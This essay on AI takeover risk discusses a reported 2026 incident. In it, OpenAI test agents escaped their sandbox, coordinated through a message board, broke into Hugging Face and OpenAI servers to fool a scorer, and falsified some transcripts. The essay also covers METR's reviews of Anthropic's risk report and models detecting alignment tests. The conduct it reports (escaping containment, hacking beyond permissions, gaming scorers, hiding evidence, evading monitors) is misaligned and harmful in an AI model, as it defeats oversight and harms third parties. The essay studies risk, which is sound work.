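Two points from other writers can answer part of Kaveh's objection. According to Astral Codex Ten, a misaligned AI in the scenario would not attack until the automated economy could keep it running without people. It doesn't need to duplicate the world's supply chains overnight or in secret, because people help it build what it needs. If construction took ten years instead of two and a half, the AI could wait. Mowshowitz distinguishes the point of no return, after which human decisions no longer change the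 outcome, from a visible takeover and from everyone's death. Slow construction may delay extinction by years without giving people back control.

This matters for Christiano's forecast because his three-year window ends in November 2029, before the attack in AI 2027. If the race ending came true on schedule, he would be right about the takeover while nearly everyone was still alive. Kaveh's argument is a strong reason to doubt extinction by 2030, but Christiano did not predict extinction by then.

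The reply leaves part of the physical problem unsolved. Until it has enough robots, an AI in control would depend on people to run power stations, repair data centres and make chips. This would not make a takeover impossible, since human rulers also depend on workers they couldn't replace. But if enough people realized what had happened and acted together, they could refuse to work or cut the power. Like Steckler's point about armies, this makes an irreversible takeover within one year harder to believe than one within three.

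## The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident and METR's review of Anthropic

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing left their intended environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. No takeover followed, but the agents did several things that a takeover would require. That makes the incident a possible precursor event, like the burnt O-rings on the Space Shuttle.

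### Ten weeks from the first note to the alarm

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. Each had to use a known weakness in a piece of software to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone, on a virtual computer cut off from the internet. Because the company wanted to measure what its models could do, it left out many of the safeguards it applies to the models its customers use. Most of the trouble came from a research model that OpenAI had never planned to release. The company gave these dates in OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026):

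| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During training, an agent leaves a note asking other agents for a missing file |
| Late May | Agents reach the internet without permission, and an OpenAI team notices this and some of the messages |
| 4–8 July | Agent activity brings down an internal service; OpenAI repairs it, wiping the agents' message board, and restarts its tests |
| 8 July | Agents set up a new message board |
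| 11–12 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 13–19 July | Agents turn to OpenAI's own network and gain full control of a research cluster |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the break-in |
| 19 July | A security alert leads OpenAI to investigate and begin stopping the tests |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible |

The managers who handled the repair in early July did not know what the team had seen in May, or how much the agents were communicating.

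Hugging Face announced that an autonomous system of AI agents had carried out the intrusion from start to finish, but it did not know which model was behind them (Hendrix, 2026, *How the OpenAI-Hugging Face Hack May Affect the Geopolitics of AI Governance*). OpenAI learned that its own agents were responsible only when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and heard that they had already been revoked (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*).

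The agents took tens of thousands of actions over one weekend, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* reports that they could have changed Hugging Face's private source code, but that the company found no sign that they had altered public models or datasets. Dubach cautions in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that such findings cover only the records the company examined.

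OpenAI also let three outside researchers study the agents' behaviour. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 of the agents joined the attack.

The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how their test's scorer worked, so that they could fool it. Early reports, such as Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, said the agents wanted to steal the answers, but they had worked out within hours how to produce the correct flag for any task. They had read about ExploitGym online and believed that the scorer would also check whether they had found the flag in the intended way, which was impossible for many of their tasks. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the attack gained them nothing.

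The investigators had only six days at OpenAI, which could redact what they published. They also had far too many transcripts to read themselves, so they relied on AI models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the incident. Platformer quotes them admitting they could not rule out that the model had lied to them. They noticed no lies, but the incident may have been worse than they know.

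### How much of a takeover it contained

| Step | Did it happen? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Unsanctioned goals | Yes, but narrow ones | Agents tried to fool the scorer, and some worked for the "swarm" instead of on their own tasks |
| Coordination | Yes | Hundreds of agents divided up the work |
| Gaining access | Yes | Agents controlled servers at two companies |
| Hiding evidence | On a small scale | About 7% of the transcripts examined contained falsified actions |
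| Delayed detection | Yes | OpenAI's alert came eight days after the break-in began |
| Lasting control | No | Agents held their access for days |
| Resistance to shutdown | No sign of it | Neither OpenAI nor the investigators describe any |
| Physical power | No | Agents acted only on computers |

The agents' goals fit Christiano's account of how training goes wrong. OpenAI found that agents had cheated in increasingly elaborate ways during one of the model's training runs, and that the training had reinforced the cheating. The company thinks this may have contributed to the attack. Some agents also collected credentials and access that might be useful to the group later, much as Carlsmith would predict. But the agents' goal was a high test score, which is very different from a goal of running the world.

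Not every agent went along. One read the message board, called the activity "clearly unethical" and declined to take part. Others acted to stop a transfer of private data. Another paused because the attack seemed to go beyond its task, but continued after another agent posted "GO" and set a six-minute deadline. This restraint is encouraging, but it did not prevent the attack. By the afternoon of 11 July, the vast majority of the agents then using the board had joined in.

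The agents also showed little concern for their own survival. To gain information for the others, some volunteered for experiments that could make them fail their tasks, and several ended their runs early as a result. Their behavior is some evidence against self-preservation, but not against loyalty to a group that humans do not control.

### Halfway to a takeover, or caught in time?

Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, had expected that a few agents had escaped separately. She wrote in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra, 2026) that compared with the cheating known six months earlier, the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". In a typical earlier case, a single agent edited a test so that it would pass, or opened a file of answers.

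Her 50% describes how far the agents' behaviour had moved in scale, cooperation, ambition and deceptiveness, and is not a probability. She argued that another jump of that size could lead agents to try to maintain a rogue deployment, meaning AI systems that keep running secretly inside a company without its control. She thought the best agents would probably be capable of this within six months, or by about the end of February 2027. She did not predict a takeover within six months, though some readers thought she had.

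A rogue deployment could then recruit newer models and weaken the systems meant to detect it. As the company handed more work to AI, the agents might come to control the development of their own successors. By then, governments and armies might depend on the same AI systems. Christiano described a similar scenario in November.

Being halfway by this measure does not mean that half of the difficulty is over. The agents found weaknesses in software, which AI models are now good at. They had not yet hidden for months from people looking for them, or gained influence over an army. In Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident*, Scott Alexander objects to calling such steps "magic", because sceptics once said the same about AI companies getting billions of dollars' worth of computing power, which the companies then did by ordinary means. This is a good reason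 not to dismiss the remaining steps, but each still needs its own evidence.

Sceptics can reply that the agents were caught and stopped, and that the test made trouble more likely. OpenAI had told the agents to hack, given many of them impossible tasks and left out its usual safeguards. In a later experiment, the company found that its ChatGPT setup could make the model more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure. Readers of Cotra's post asked why OpenAI had not simply disconnected the machines from the internet. SAN's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa* reports that the researcher Johannes Klingebiel thought the companies seemed to blame the model.

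The sceptics are right that better precautions would probably have prevented this attack, but their account of how it was stopped is less convincing. The attack on Hugging Face wound down after many of the agents' runs ended on 12 July, a week before OpenAI's alert, and the investigators did not know why so many had ended at once. OpenAI interrupted the later intrusion into its own network. It says its current monitors would have raised the alarm more than a day before the break-in, but it had improved its monitoring techniques with the benefit of hindsight. People can credit either safeguards or luck for the outcome, as they can with the nuclear near misses.

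One reader of Cotra's post doubted that "rogue agency" was the right description, since the agents may just have been trying very hard to complete their task. That may well be true, but it isn't very reassuring, because an agent that only wants to raise its score can still take over a server, and Christiano's argument doesn't require any other motive.

### How far the incident should move an estimate

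To see how much the incident tells us about takeover, we can compare two views. Suppose that on the high-risk view, a takeover within three years has a 30% chance, and on the low-risk view it has a 1% chance. Someone who gives the high-risk view a credence of 20% would start with an overall estimate of:

0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 1% = 6.8%

If training tends to produce agents that work against whoever scores them, an incident like this by the end of 2026 was fairly likely, say 60%. On the low-risk view it could also happen, because companies sometimes test powerful models carelessly, so we might give it 20%. The Bayes factor is then 3. It raises the odds of the high-risk view from 1:4 to 3:4, which is a credence of 43%, and the overall estimate becomes:

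0.43 × 30% + 0.57 × 1% ≈ 13%

The risk estimate has roughly doubled. More incidents like this could not raise it above 30%, the high-risk view's own estimate, unless they also changed that view. For someone who began with a 2% credence in the high-risk view, the risk estimate would rise from 1.6% to 2.7%.

All of these numbers are illustrative, and the factor of 3 is the easiest to dispute. AI systems have cheated on their tasks for at least a decade, and OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in these experiments, so even a rare tendency had many chances to appear. Other organisations have had such problems too. Agents acted against real people during one of the tests run by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), apparently the GitHub case that Christiano cited. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) calls this one of several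 such incidents across the sector. If capable models and careless testing make such incidents likely on either view, the probabilities of seeing one might be 90% and 70%. The Bayes factor would then be about 1.3, and the estimate would rise only from 6.8% to 8%.

The scale of the cooperation and the attempts to falsify transcripts are reasons for a higher Bayes factor, but surprise alone is not. If people on the high-risk side had given such an incident a 6% chance and those on the low-risk side 2%, both would have been surprised, and the Bayes factor would still be 3.

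Predictions made before the incident are a better guide. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 project, sceptics said they would become more worried if AI systems sought power in the real world. Agents in the incident gathered access for a swarm, which is a modest form of seeking power, so those sceptics would find it hard to argue that the incident has no bearing on the question.

Several incidents from the same summer should not each count as a factor of 3, because they may share causes such as similar training methods and weak test environments. Applying the factor to Christiano's September figure of 15% would also be a mistake, because he published it after the incident.

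The response to the incident may also have reduced the risk. OpenAI paused part of the training of its latest models and, in late August, was still holding back its largest planned training run. It now requires the kind of monitoring that was missing in July. AISI suspended its most dangerous tests while it tightened security. The incident is evidence that the risk in July was higher than many people thought, but the response should lower the later risk from the same weaknesses.

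### Safe because they are weak

In August, Anthropic published a 186-page assessment of the risks from its own models. The company had raised its risk rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) bases this rating on several claims. The company thought its models were unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, and very unlikely to be severely misaligned across most situations without anyone noticing. If they were misaligned in that way, it thought its safeguards were only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe. The case for safety therefore depends heavily on the models being either weak or well aligned.

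METR reviewed this argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training, and thought its evidence was far from enough to rule out misalignment with confidence. They also doubted that their own methods would have revealed a higher risk if there had been one. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public, they thought its monitoring was weaker than it looked from outside.

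The review was fairly light, based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it removed nothing, and Jurkovic and colleagues did not change their conclusions. Their agreement is mildly reassuring about the models of July 2026, but much less so about later ones because of the reason they gave.

Suppose one model has a 20% chance of being misaligned but, if it is, only a 0.5% chance of succeeding in a takeover. Another has a 0.2% chance of being misaligned but a 50% chance of succeeding if it is. Both carry the same risk:

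20% × 0.5% = 0.1%

0.2% × 50% = 0.1%

Now suppose developers make the weaker model as capable as the stronger one, and nothing else changes. Its risk rises from 0.1% to 10%, while the other model's risk stays at 0.1%. A year of using either model before the change would almost certainly have passed without a takeover, so we could not have told from the record which one we had.

If Jurkovic and colleagues are right, existing models are more like the first. In that case, AI has not taken over mostly because it could not, and its past safety predicts little about stronger systems. The 20% in the example is invented, so it is not evidence that those systems will be dangerous. But a sceptic who expects AI to keep not taking over needs evidence that stronger models will be aligned or that people will be able to contain them.

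METR had much more access for a second review, published in November, which covered the risk from AI systems that automate AI research. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. The models' weakness, which kept the risk low, may therefore not last long.

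METR's difficulty in ruling out misalignment extends to other AI companies besides Anthropic. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that nobody has a settled method for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. Companies publish alignment test results, but outsiders can hardly tell whether training made the models safer or only taught them to do well on the tests.

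### When a model suspects a test

Evidence now supports Christiano's warning that AI systems can recognise a test. AISI tested a version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release and found that in 96% of cases the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) draws on this finding. AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) reports that OpenAI has also said its newer models can often tell when someone is testing them.

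Suppose that an aligned model always passes a certain test, while a misaligned one passes only 20% of the time if it suspects nothing. A pass is then five times as likely from an aligned model. It lowers a 10% credence in misalignment to about 2%. Now suppose that the misaligned model suspects a test 96% of the time and always behaves well when it does. Its chance of passing becomes:

0.96 × 100% + 0.04 × 20% = 96.8%

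The Bayes factor in favour of alignment falls from 5 to 1.03, and the same pass lowers the 10% credence only to 9.7%.

More tests would help if the model's suspicions came and went at random. A misaligned model would then have only about a 4% chance of passing 100 such tests, so a perfect record would be strong evidence of alignment. But the few tests that arouse no suspicion may be the ones where the model has little to gain from misbehaving, in which case passing even a large number of them would be weak evidence.

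The 96% figure does not show that Mythos 5.2 was hiding anything. An honest model may also notice that a situation looks artificial, and a model can consider that it is being tested without believing it. A model that always suspected a test, even in ordinary use, might always behave well. The danger comes from a model that can tell tests from ordinary use, or that waits for an opportunity no tester could convincingly fake.

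The agents in July knew they were in a test, and they misbehaved anyway. They were trying to satisfy a scorer that, as far as they knew, rewarded successful hacking. An alignment test rewards good behaviour, so an agent with the same habit of working for the score would pass.

Researchers can partly avoid this problem by monitoring models during ordinary work, usually by having one AI system review another's actions and the reasoning it writes while planning them. But AISI found that several properties that make this monitoring possible are weakening. Good behaviour is therefore becoming harder to interpret, though bad behaviour in an alignment test is still informative because a model that detects signs of such a test has a strong incentive to pass it.
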